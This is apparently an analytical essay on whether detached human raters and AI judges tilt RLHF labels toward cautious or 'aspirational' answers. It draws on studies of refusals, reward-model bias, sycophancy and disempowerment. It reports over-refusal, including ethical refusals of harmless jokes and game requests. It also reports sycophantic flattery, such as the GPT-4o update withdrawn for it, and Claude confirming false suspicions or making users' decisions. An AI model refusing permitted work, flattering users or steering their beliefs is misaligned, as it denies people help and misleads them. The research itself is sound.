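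Annotators for HelpSteer3 also had to justify each preference in 10 to 50 words, without vague statements or phrases such as "I think that". This probably favours qualities that are easy to defend. An annotator could write that a response warns about side effects, but not merely that they would rather read it. However, the option that is easier to defend may not be the should option. In the poster experiment by Wilson and colleagues, students who had to think about their reasons chose humorous posters more often than other students, who almost always chose an impressionist print. Choosing a poster is very different from rating chatbot answers, but the result leaves it uncertain whether requiring justifications makes preference labels more or less aspirational.

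Wang, Zeng and colleagues counted keywords in the justifications. About half contained a word related to correctness, about half contained one related to clarity or relevance, and 31 percent contained one related to length or detail. The count had no category for immediate or lasting benefit, so it doesn't show whether annotators considered either. It also can't show how the requirement affected their choices, because every annotator had to meet it.

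Supervision could have a similar effect. For the first HelpSteer dataset, annotators had to pass a training course and preliminary assignments to join, and reviewers checked their work. Annotators who want to keep such a job have a reason to choose the answer a reviewer would accept, even if they would prefer the other one themselves. Reviewers can spot an omission more easily than they can tell that an answer was tiresome. This suggests that supervision pushes annotators towards complete and careful answers, but the argument is plausible reasoning and isn't based on an experiment on raters.

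### Haste and fatigue

A worker who earns more by finishing more comparisons has a reason to hurry, and hurried or tired people may go by their first reaction. In the choice experiments, relying on first reactions favoured want options, and people who had to keep seven digits in mind chose the cake more often. Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac (2007), in *Decision making*, had people choose among responses to political and social problems either quickly or at leisure. Both groups selected responses they had rated as pleasant, but the leisurely group did so less. Pleasure at reading a policy proposal is rather different from an immediate reward, so this adds only weak support.

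Fatigue may matter less for raters than for people deciding about their own lives. Polman and Vohs (2016) proposed that choosing for others is less taxing than choosing for oneself. They noted that several states that counteract mental depletion, such as a positive mood or abstract thinking, resemble how people feel when they decide for somebody else.

It is also unclear which chatbot answer people would prefer at first glance. Cake looks more appealing than fruit salad, but a sleep programme with headings and lists may look better than a single sentence because the rater hasn't yet tried to read it. A hurried rater might therefore prefer the answer that looks thorough, while a hurried user, who has to find the advice in it, would not. So although haste makes people choose more indulgent snacks, it could increase the difference between raters and users when answers differ in length or format.

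### How detached are real set-ups?

Developers collect preferences in several ways, and in some of them the rater may need the answer. Contractors who labelled data for OpenAI's InstructGPT models (Ouyang et al., 2022) judged answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers. For the preference data that Anthropic released in 2022, workers held their own conversations with a model and picked the better of two replies as they went. These workers knew what they meant by their questions, but had often made them up for the job. On public arenas, which are websites that compare models, visitors enter their own prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. Some visitors need the answer, while others are only testing the models.

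| Set-up | Source of the prompt | Does the rater need the answer? | What the rater does | Detachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Mostly OpenAI's customers | No | Ranks four to nine answers | High |
| Anthropic's conversations, 2022 | The worker | Seldom | Picks between two replies during the chat | Medium |
| HelpSteer3, 2025 | Other people's chats with ChatGPT | No | Scores two answers, compares them and gives reasons | High |
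| Public arenas | The visitor | Sometimes | Votes between two unnamed models | Low to medium |
| Comparison prompts in ChatGPT | The user | Usually | Picks one of two replies | Low |
| AI judges | Any source | No | Scores or compares answers as instructed | High |

Even the set-up closest to ordinary use differs from it. A user who gets two replies from ChatGPT needs an answer, but she still chooses by joint evaluation, comparing the replies side by side. Paid raters also compare two answers, so the display could not explain any difference between her picks and theirs. Even if their picks matched, she might have been happier with the other answer had she seen it alone.

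HelpSteer3 is even further from real use than the table shows. Its prompts come from real conversations, some of them several turns long, but for licensing reasons Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with replies from other models. An annotator may therefore see a user's follow-up after a reply the user never saw. The researchers inspected about a hundred such conversations and found that they were rarely unnatural.

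The analogy is weakest when the judge is an AI. The datasets UltraFeedback and Nectar, both from 2023, used OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of human annotators. A language model has no work of its own to put off, so present bias in the ordinary sense cannot explain its labels, which depend on its training and instructions. If that training included detached human labels that favored aspirational responses, the judge could reproduce the skew. Wang and colleagues also note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers, a bias unrelated to wants and shoulds.

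Paid human raters were still used in 2025 and 2026. HelpSteer3 drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Raters of scientific answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed software engineering experience. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for annotation, even though they had access to the strongest models. Google's 2026 summary and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 confirm that human preferences were still used, but their descriptions are too brief to show how detached the raters were.

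The move to specialist raters could narrow the gap between raters and users for some tasks. A software engineer comparing two bug fixes doesn't need either, but she has needed many like them at work and can judge which one a colleague would use. But a sleep medicine specialist might widen it, because she knows better than most users what they ought to do.

### Which labels survive quality control?

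Developers rarely train on every label they collect, and their filters can change the balance between want and should options. For both HelpSteer datasets, three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The researchers kept the three judgments closest to one another. They dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points, and left it out of reward-model training if their average rounded to zero. These rules leave only pairs on which all three remaining judgments favour the same answer.

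Keeping only the pairs on which all raters agree makes a majority preference look stronger. Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer the sleep programme to the single sentence, and three raters independently judge each of many similar pairs. All three will choose the programme in about 34 percent of the pairs and the single sentence in about 3 percent. The rule drops the rest, so the programme wins about 93 percent of the pairs that remain. The rule would exaggerate a preference for want options in the same way. It also removes many of the pairs on which raters are evenly divided, which may well include real conflicts between want and should.

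Labels from users need a different filter, because a company cannot easily ask a user to judge the same pair twice or mix test questions into her conversations. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li propose showing users one answer from a stronger model, A, and one from a weaker model, B. They assume that a user picks A with this probability:

P(user picks A) = 1/2 + attentiveness × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the share of people who would prefer A's answer. Attentiveness runs from 0, for a user who clicks at random, to 1, for one who chooses as carefully as an ideal annotator. If p averages 70 percent and a user picks A 54 percent of the time, her attentiveness is 0.2, so the company would probably discard her labels.

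A careful user with different preferences can look like a careless one. Suppose A usually gives hints and B usually gives solutions. A student who reads every pair closely, but picks the solution almost half the time because she has work to hand in, would also get a score of 0.2. In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume that all users share an average preference for A, and they suggest estimating it from a few dozen pairs labelled by engineers or language experts. The company would then be judging its users against offline labels, and the filter could remove the differences that would reveal an aspirational tilt. Cai and Li say that their model can allow for users who differ, but they also show that clicks alone cannot distinguish a weak preference from a lack of attention. They report that filtering improved alignment in their experiments.

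Filtering annotators by consistency can also change judgments of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and raised the average harm rating.

In their abstract, the researchers report a shift in average ratings of more than 13 points, but in the body of the paper, 13.19 points is the difference between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts changed when the researchers used only the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they used only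 the less consistent half.

The way the researchers measured consistency may explain part of the result. They grouped prompts by theme and counted an annotator as inconsistent if her ratings varied a lot within a theme, compared with how much they varied in random groups of prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ in how dangerous they are. An annotator who rates a mild question about weapons at 10 and a request for bomb-making instructions at 90 is making a sensible distinction, but she looks less consistent than a stricter annotator who rates both at 90. Other results in the paper do not have this problem, such as one annotator's ratings of 100 for a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 for an equivalent request in different words.

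The finding is only indirect evidence about caution, because the annotators rated requests and did not choose between cautious and direct answers. People who see more harm in a request may well prefer a refusal. If so, a developer who kept only consistent annotators would get more cautious labels. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model to test this. They also had no ratings from the people who needed the answers, so it is unclear whether the stricter annotators were closer to users' preferences or further from them. Haste cannot fully explain the permissive ratings, since inconsistency persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks.

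## How would a tilt in the labels reach the assistant?

A small tilt in the labels can become a large one in the assistant, because training favours the higher-scoring answer even when its lead is slight. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this could happen, and is not an estimate for any real assistant.

### A hint and a finished answer

Suppose every answer has an immediate benefit, u, and a later benefit, v. A detached rater ranks answers by u + v, while a user with present bias ranks them by u + beta × v, where beta is less than 1. Milkman and colleagues apply this model, which they take from the economist Laibson, to films.

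In a simpler version of the example of the student with the homework equation, a hint has an immediate benefit of 2 and a later benefit of 6, while a finished answer has an immediate benefit of 5 and a later benefit of 2. The last column of the table uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in value into a share of choices.

| Who chooses | Value of the hint | Value of the finished answer | Share choosing the hint |
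|---|---|---|---|
| Detached rater | 8 | 7 | 73% |
| Student, beta 0.94 | 7.6 | 6.9 | 68% |
| Student, beta 0.75 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 50% |
| Student, beta 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 27% |

The order flips at a beta of 0.75. The aspirational tilt is 46 percentage points at a beta of 0.5. With the weaker average biases that Xueting Wang reports, it would be 5 points for money (beta of 0.94) and 23 points for other rewards (beta of 0.75).

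The rater and the student disagree about the hint's lead by (1 − beta) times the difference in later benefit. Here that is half of 4, or 2 points. Present bias creates no tilt between two answers with the same later benefit, even if one is much more pleasant to read.

### What training adds

A reward model that fits the rater's choices scores the hint one point above the finished answer. The developer then trains the assistant to earn a high average score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and it averages these logarithms over the answers the trained assistant gives. A number t sets the weight of the penalty. (Papers often call this number beta, which here means present bias.)

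This problem has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in an appendix and Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, works through line by line. Each answer contributes its score minus t times the logarithm of new over old probability. Dividing by t and combining the terms leaves a single logarithm, which compares the new probability with the old probability times exp(score / t). Once the latter quantities are rescaled to add up to 1, the average of that logarithm is itself a KL divergence, apart from a constant. A KL divergence is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the best possible assistant has:

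new probability = old probability × exp(score / t) ÷ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

With two answers, training multiplies the odds of the hint by exp(score gap / t). Suppose the starting model gives hints and finished answers equally often. At t = 1, the trained assistant gives the hint 73 percent of the time, as often as raters chose it. At t = 0.25, it gives the hint 98 percent of the time. If the developer had trained on the choices of students with a beta of 0.5, the assistant would give the hint 2 percent of the time at the same t. The 46-point gap between the raters' and students' choices becomes a 96-point gap between the two assistants.

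Nearly even labels can have a visible effect too. If raters prefer the hint by 52 to 48, the score gap is only 0.08 points, but at t = 0.1 the assistant gives the hint about 69 percent of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which 51 percent of labellers prefer one answer and the developer trains with no penalty. The ideal result is then an assistant that always gives that answer.

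The tilt does not have to affect every rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, examine a different possible bias, in which distressing work changes what raters prefer. In one of their examples, a fifth of the labels come from affected raters, who are 15 points more likely to pick a certain kind of answer. This raises the overall share of labels favouring that kind of answer by three points, say from 50 to 53 percent, and the score gap by about 0.12. At t = 0.1, the assistant would then have a 77 percent chance of choosing the favoured answer. Collecting more labels would not remove the bias, because averaging cancels only random errors. The paper presents this bias as a hypothesis and does not measure its size in real labels.

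It is hard to say which value of t is realistic. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing t by that constant, so a t of 0.1 at one company may correspond to a t of 1 at another. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert adds that the usual choice is now a small fixed penalty, and that many recipes for reasoning models and agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have none.

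Without a penalty the formula no longer applies, but the assistant does not necessarily end up giving only one answer. Developers can stop training early, and reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model anyway. The 98 percent figure applies to the ideal end point of training, which real training only approximates.

The effect also depends on the starting model. If it gives hints only 10 percent of the time, the trained assistant gives them 23 percent of the time at t = 1 and 86 percent at t = 0.25. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small open models and found that the starting model often put nearly all the probability on one answer of the pair, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since each additional word makes an exact text less probable. When the starting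 model favors one answer this strongly, a modest tilt in the labels may change little, and the trained assistant will never give an answer that the starting model never gives, whatever its score.

Some developers also use the reward model to choose the highest-scoring of several drafts. If each draft has an even chance of being a hint, and every hint scores slightly above every finished answer, the best of four will be a hint 94 percent of the time. A larger lead would not change that figure, because the choice depends only on the order of the scores.

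### When the tilt shrinks or reverses

Labels may favour hints for homework and finished answers for office work. If the reward model distinguishes the two kinds of request, it will reproduce both preferences, and training will push the assistant further towards hints on homework and finished answers on office work. The average over all requests could then show no tilt even though the assistant's behaviour had changed a lot on each kind. If the reward model does not distinguish them, the opposing labels will largely cancel out.

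Research on sycophancy provides evidence that the direction of the tilt differs between prompts. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of drafts made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the prompts where correction scored higher. The experiment didn't test aspirational answers, but the mechanism should be the same for any feature that raises the reward model's score.

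When optimisation is strong, a type of response can become more common even if its average score is lower. For example, an assistant might start out giving hints and finished answers equally often, with ten equally likely hints. Nine score half a point below the finished answer, and one scores two points above it, so the average hint scores lower. A heavy penalty (t = 10) makes hints very slightly less common. At t = 0.25, the assistant gives a hint more than 99 percent of the time, almost always the high-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues prove the general result that a feature becomes more common if it correlates positively with exp(score / t) among the starting model's answers. At small t, a few very high scores can determine whether it does.

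Errors can outweigh a tilt. If the hint loses three points for a wrong step, it falls two points behind the finished answer, and at t = 0.25 the assistant almost never gives the hint. Strong optimisation then helps the student. But reward models do not always give correctness the most weight. *SteerRM* (2026) cites RM-Bench, a benchmark on which many reward models did little better than chance at hard comparisons that controlled for style. An automatic check of the final result would be more reliable, but it might reject every hint, because a hint contains no final result to check.

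Developers may also combine several rewards. Suppose one reward model learns from raters and scores the hint one point above the finished answer, while another learns from students, with a beta of 0.5, and scores it one point below. Adding the scores with equal weight produces a tie, and doubling the weight of the students' model makes the finished answer win. These weights are hard to set in advance. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, a reward based on users' thumbs ratings overpowered the main rewards in an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days because the model had become extremely sycophantic.

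### From useful caution to stray caveats

The reward model has only each answer's text to score, although the example so far has assumed that it can measure the answer's benefits. If raters prefer answers that warn a tenant about eviction, the reward model may learn to value warnings when the user faces a serious risk. It may also learn a cruder rule, such as adding half a point for any caveat. At t = 0.25, that bonus multiplies the odds of a caveat by more than seven, including in an answer about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin.

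An experiment in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) suggests how such a bonus can arise by accident. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs in which the more polite answer was preferred. The polite answers also happened to be 29 percent longer and to contain 37 percent more hedging words. The model was already sensitive to length before this training, but on a separate set of answers, the correlation between its preferences and hedging rose from 0.07 before the training to 0.26 after it. The researchers suspect that this is why the model still preferred some harmful answers, which hedged more than the harmless ones in that test. The result is only suggestive, because a correlation can't separate hedging from other features of polite answers.

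Reward models can even score answers higher for features that people dislike. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested answers rewritten to exaggerate one feature at a time, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people. An assistant could therefore become wordy or vague even if its raters didn't prefer such answers, so wordiness in an assistant is weak evidence that its raters liked long answers.

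The direction of these errors also varies. Researchers can test this with answers to mathematics questions, which can be lengthened without becoming wrong. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model gave verbose answers higher scores, but some state-of-the-art ones overcorrected and penalised them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that standard reward models had a marked bias against longer answers in mathematical reasoning. So even if raters favoured effortful explanations, an assistant trained on their labels might give shorter ones.

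### Can labels reveal present bias?

A developer who knew beta could work out how much of the gap between raters and users comes from present bias. But the raters' choices contain no information about beta, because it does not appear in u + v. The students' choices do depend on beta, but they are not enough to identify it, because a student may choose the finished answer out of impatience or because the hint would never be much use to her.

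In the example, raters put the hint one point ahead and students put it one point behind. All the rows below fit both results perfectly, so combining the two sets of choices is not enough to tell which row is correct.

| Beta | Hint's immediate benefit minus the finished answer's | Hint's later benefit minus the finished answer's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −3 | 4 |
| 0.75 | −7 | 8 |
| 0.9 | −19 | 20 |

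Collecting more pairs of answers doesn't solve the problem. Each new pair adds two measurements, one from raters and one from students, and two unknowns, the differences in immediate and later benefit. Beta is also unknown, so there is always one more unknown than there are measurements.

A separate measurement of immediate benefit would supply the missing information. If the developer learned that the hint is 3 points worse in the moment, they could infer from the raters' choices that it is 4 points better later, and from the students' choices that beta is 0.5. However, the measurement would have to be on the same scale as the scores, and a student's satisfaction rating may not be.

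Economists have faced versions of this problem. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) proves that the timing of task completion cannot reveal present bias without data on how much people value being able to continue. The proof applies only to that setting, and the paper notes that other behaviour, such as paying to restrict one's own future choices, is more informative. A student who turned on an option to block finished answers during exam season would provide this kind of evidence.

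Richer records of choices can help too. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, shows that present bias and immediate benefit can both be recovered from how choices change over time when there is a known end date, assuming people foresee their own bias. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study an approach that relies instead on assuming that some factors don't affect immediate benefit. They find that this usually narrows beta down in principle, but that precise estimates are difficult because the assumptions don't capture preference reversals well.

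*Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) mentions another remedy, observing the same person in different environments. Offline labels and in-use choices come from different environments, but usually also from different people. Raters may misjudge what a hint is worth to a student, which would produce a gap between the labels and the choices even if the student had no present bias.

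Differences in care could cause the same confusion. Suppose students have no present bias and value both answers as raters do, but choose less carefully, so their choices imply that the hint leads by half a point instead of a full point. A developer who knew the hint's immediate benefit but overlooked the carelessness would calculate a beta of about 0.88 and conclude that the students were slightly impatient.

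## Do offline judgments favour more cautious answers than users do?

AI judges tolerate one kind of caution, refusing a request on ethical grounds, more than users do. It is much less clear whether human raters share that tolerance. The best test would be to show the same answers to paid raters and to people who need those answers, but the most relevant studies compare users with AI judges or with a reward model, or look at users alone.

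### How Chatbot Arena voters treat refusals

Chatbot Arena users can vote for an answer or declare a tie, and few vote for a refusal. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of the site's comparisons, excluding conversations with more than one prompt, where users might have been trying to get around an earlier refusal.

Pasch distinguished refusals, where the model doesn't attempt the task, from disclaimers, where it states a reservation and then answers. Both can be ethical (the model cites harm, law or decency) or technical (it lacks an ability or some information, such as today's gold price). Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand to train a classifier, which correctly sorted 88 percent of a separate test set.

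Ethical refusals won 8 percent of their comparisons and technical refusals won 16 percent. Normal answers, with neither a refusal nor a disclaimer, won 36 percent, lost 33 percent and tied the rest. Against normal answers, ethical refusals won only 4 percent of comparisons, but ethical disclaimers won 27 percent. Voters therefore objected far more to getting no answer than to getting a cautious one. A reply that tells the tenant whether she may withhold rent and warns her about eviction is closer to a disclaimer than to a refusal.

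Many of these refusals were probably not aspirational, because they offered the user no later benefit. About 70 percent of the ethical refusals responded to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag, including light-hearted jokes and requests for help cheating in video games. Even refusing a dangerous request may protect other people rather than the person asking, and the definition of a should option counts only benefits to the person choosing. Voters were slightly more tolerant of ethical refusals when the tool had flagged the prompt, preferring them in 11 percent of comparisons, against 7 percent when it had not.

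Among ethical refusals, an answer one standard deviation longer had a win rate about 9 percentage points higher. Longer refusals often give reasons or suggest alternatives, so voters may have been rewarding that help.

Arena votes are only partly like choices made in ordinary use, because voters see two answers side by side. Refusals were evidently still unpopular in that format, although voters might have liked them even less if they had seen them alone.

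### How AI judges rated the same refusals

In a second study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had two AI models released in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, judge the same pairs of answers.

| Type of refusal | Judge | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Arena voters | 8% | 51% | 41% | −43 points |
| Ethical | GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | −19 points |
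| Ethical | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | −31 points |
| Technical | Arena voters | 16% | 46% | 39% | −30 points |
| Technical | GPT-4o | 27% | 59% | 14% | −32 points |
| Technical | Llama 3 70B | 24% | 66% | 9% | −42 points |

GPT-4o picked ethical refusals as winners almost four times as often as voters did, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The AI judges declared far fewer ties, and many of the voters' ties probably came from pairs in which both models refused. When a judge picks a winner between two refusals, it adds one win and one loss, so the win rate for refusals rises even if the judge favours refusals no more than voters do.

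Subtracting losses from wins removes this effect. On that measure, ethical refusals still did 24 points better with GPT-4o than with voters, and 12 points better with Llama. Technical refusals did almost exactly as well with GPT-4o as with voters, and worse with Llama. Pasch's own analysis, which adjusts for answer length and similarity to the prompt, also found the AI judges more lenient than voters towards ethical refusals but not technical ones.

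Developers who train on these offline judgments could end up with assistants that refuse more often than users would like. But the judgments come from AI models, not human raters. Pasch suspects that these models favour ethical refusals because their developers trained them to value safety, but had no access to that training. If so, that preference could come from a company's written policy as easily as from human labels.

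The AI judges' leniency also did not extend to ethical disclaimers, a milder form of caution. Voters preferred answers with these disclaimers 38 percent of the time and rejected them 34 percent of the time, while GPT-4o and Llama each chose them as often as they rejected them. If AI judges rewarded caution in general, they should have favoured these answers more than voters did.

### What people do after a refusal

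Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how refusals affect users' behaviour in two public collections of chatbot conversations. Models answer with some randomness, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil an almost identical one in another. For example, two users sent the open model Vicuna-13b the same request for a gangster's speech. The user it refused left, and the other sent another message.

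Kireyev compared many such conversations, all with prompts that carried at least a slight risk, and adjusted for each prompt's content and riskiness. Thirteen samples, each covering one model in one set of conversations, had enough data for a precise estimate. A refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of them and had no clear effect in the other six.

The adjustment greatly changed the results for some models. With the open model Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjustment shrank the gap to about 3 points, and it was no longer statistically significant. People who send risky prompts are less likely to continue whatever the model replies, so a simple comparison overstates how many users leave because of a refusal.

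The type of user mattered too. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points for a refusal in a general sample of conversations, but only 2.9 points in a sample that Kireyev had weighted towards risky prompts.

Users can stay in a conversation without approving of the answers. In one sample of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was very uncertain. Of the messages they sent after a refusal, 78 percent repeated or escalated the request. Someone who leaves may be annoyed or may have accepted that the model wouldn't help. Kireyev's method shows that refusals drive some users away, but it can't show whether offline raters would have been more forgiving, because none judged the same answers.

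*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (made-up answers), and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Being more satisfied with a made-up answer than with a refusal looks like choosing a want option only if the person could tell the answer was made up; otherwise she has made a mistake.

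In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants picked a topic and chatted with a model about it. They reacted most negatively to direct refusals, while partial help worsened their reactions least compared with full help. The type of response explained about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the answer, and the user's intent explained only 0.04 percent. Participants probably had little personal need for the answers, so they were in a similar position to paid raters. Their reactions suggest that having little need for an answer is not enough to make people welcome a refusal.

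If both users and study participants dislike refusals, the refusals in deployed assistants probably come in large part from company policy, so they are weak evidence that the assistants' human raters preferred caution. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated from Arena votes that companies' proprietary models gave better answers than open ones but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for risky prompts. Companies that accept this disadvantage presumably have legal or ethical reasons for refusing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that most of the models it tested gave ethical reasons for their refusals, and Arena voters disliked this kind of refusal most.

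### Thumbs up for answers that take over

Caution can also mean declining to confirm a user's suspicion or to make a personal decision for her. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations in which Anthropic's Claude may have been too willing to do these things. They used language models to flag three kinds of risk, which they call disempowerment potential:

- Claude could distort what a user believes, for example by confirming that her relatives are spying on her.
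- It could distort her value judgments, for example by declaring that her partner is toxic.
- It could distort her actions, for example by writing romantic messages that she sends word for word.

In 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, each kind of severe case occurred less than once in a thousand conversations. Moderate and severe cases together were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent.

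The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher share of thumbs up than the overall baseline. The pattern was similar across subject areas, so it did not arise just because people rated personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

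The share of thumbs up fell well below the baseline when a conversation showed that the user's actions or value judgments had actually been distorted. Users in these conversations often expressed regret, such as "it wasn't me" from people who had sent messages that Claude had drafted. However, users who had apparently adopted a false belief gave a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline.

Both results follow partly from the method, because a user who writes that she regrets a message is already complaining, and one who thanks Claude for opening her eyes is already praising it. The regret still suggests that the timing of a rating matters, since the same user might well have rated the draft favourably before sending it.

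### A reward model with no clear leaning

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, favours such answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which a user invited Claude to confirm a claim or tell her what to do. They kept the 360 that most readily drew disempowering answers from a smaller Claude model that had been told to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each conversation without those instructions, and Opus judged which answers supported the distortion.

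The researchers used a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the best answer from increasingly large sets of up to 32. As the sets grew, disempowering answers should have become more common among those selected if the model favoured them, or rarer if it penalised them. Their share did not change substantially.

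A flat average can hide strong preferences on individual prompts. In one example, a tired user with a report due asked the assistant to "just decide" for her. One answer told her to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other told her to eat first, but added that she knew her situation best and asked what seemed doable. The preference model scored the first answer 0.84 and the second −0.14. The researchers chose this example to show the model favouring a disempowering answer, so it doesn't indicate how often that happens.

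The two tests are consistent with an aspirational tilt. Users gave unusually high ratings to conversations in which Claude took over, while a preference model trained partly to imitate preferences was neutral. Sharma and colleagues also note this difference. But the tests differ in too many ways to establish a tilt.

Users rated whole conversations, while the preference model compared single answers to the same final message. A user might click thumbs up because of a useful answer that came ten messages before Claude called her partner toxic.

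The users also had no alternative answer to compare. Suppose people who ask Claude to make decisions for them give a thumbs up 80 percent of the time, whatever it replies, and everyone else does so 70 percent of the time. Most of the flagged conversations would come from the first group, so flagged conversations would have higher ratings even though nobody preferred the flagged answers. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how users would have rated a different reply, and argue only that the ratings should have been lower if users had noticed this behaviour and disliked it. This is a reasonable argument that users didn't strongly dislike the behaviour, but it doesn't show that they preferred it.

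The prompts also differed. Users rated real conversations, most of which carried little risk of disempowerment, while the preference model was tested on invented ones that the researchers had selected because they tended to draw disempowering answers. The model might have shown a clear preference on the conversations that users rated, or users might have been neutral about the invented ones.

Finally, it is unclear whose judgments the preference model had learned. The paper does not state that all the model's training data were labels from people who did not need the answers. If Anthropic also used AI judgments or written principles, the model's neutrality could come from those.

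The disempowering answer also may not always be the want option. In another of the paper's examples, a parent asks whether to give in to a three-year-old who is screaming because the television is off. Both answers advise keeping it off, which is the should option because it is harder now but better later. They differ mainly in how firmly they tell the parent what to do. A preference for bossier answers may therefore be a preference for clear instructions.

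### Flattery with and without a personal stake

Flattery is easier to classify as a want option. Someone who has treated a friend badly will enjoy hearing that she was right, but she may then lose the friend because she doesn't apologise. If detachment made people favour should options in general, raters judging a stranger's quarrel would reward flattery less than people discussing their own quarrels do.

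Offline judgments sometimes reward agreeing with the user. Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, citing a 2023 paper that Sharma wrote with other co-authors. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured agreeing with a user's mistake on a minority of prompts. If labels always leaned towards the aspirational answer, these models should have consistently favoured correcting the mistake.

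*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing detached and involved people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict in which most people thought the narrator was in the wrong. They imagined being the narrator and read an AI answer that said they were either right or wrong. In another, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

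In both experiments, participants who received flattery were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the answers about 9 percent higher for quality. The table shows how many points flattery added to each rating. Participants rated quality and likelihood of reuse from 1 to 7, and trust from 0 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
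|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |

If labels had a general aspirational tilt, the numbers in the middle column would be smaller, but all four are slightly larger. The differences could easily be due to chance. Based on the published confidence intervals, the true effect on quality could be anywhere from about 0.2 points smaller to about 0.6 points larger for imagined conflicts than for real ones. The results show no sign of an aspirational tilt, though a small one is still possible.

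The people who imagined a conflict are only a rough stand-in for paid raters. The researchers asked them to put themselves in the narrator's place and write a message to the other person in the dispute, which may have given them some of the narrator's wish to be right. Paid raters have less reason to identify with the user, and they usually compare two answers, whereas each participant saw only one version. The two experiments also used different conflicts, and one involved a single answer and the other a whole conversation.

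The unflattering model in the live experiment was also rather harsh, since its instructions were to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have preferred the flattering model because the other one was unfair to them. An answer that gently pointed out the friend's side might have done better against flattery.

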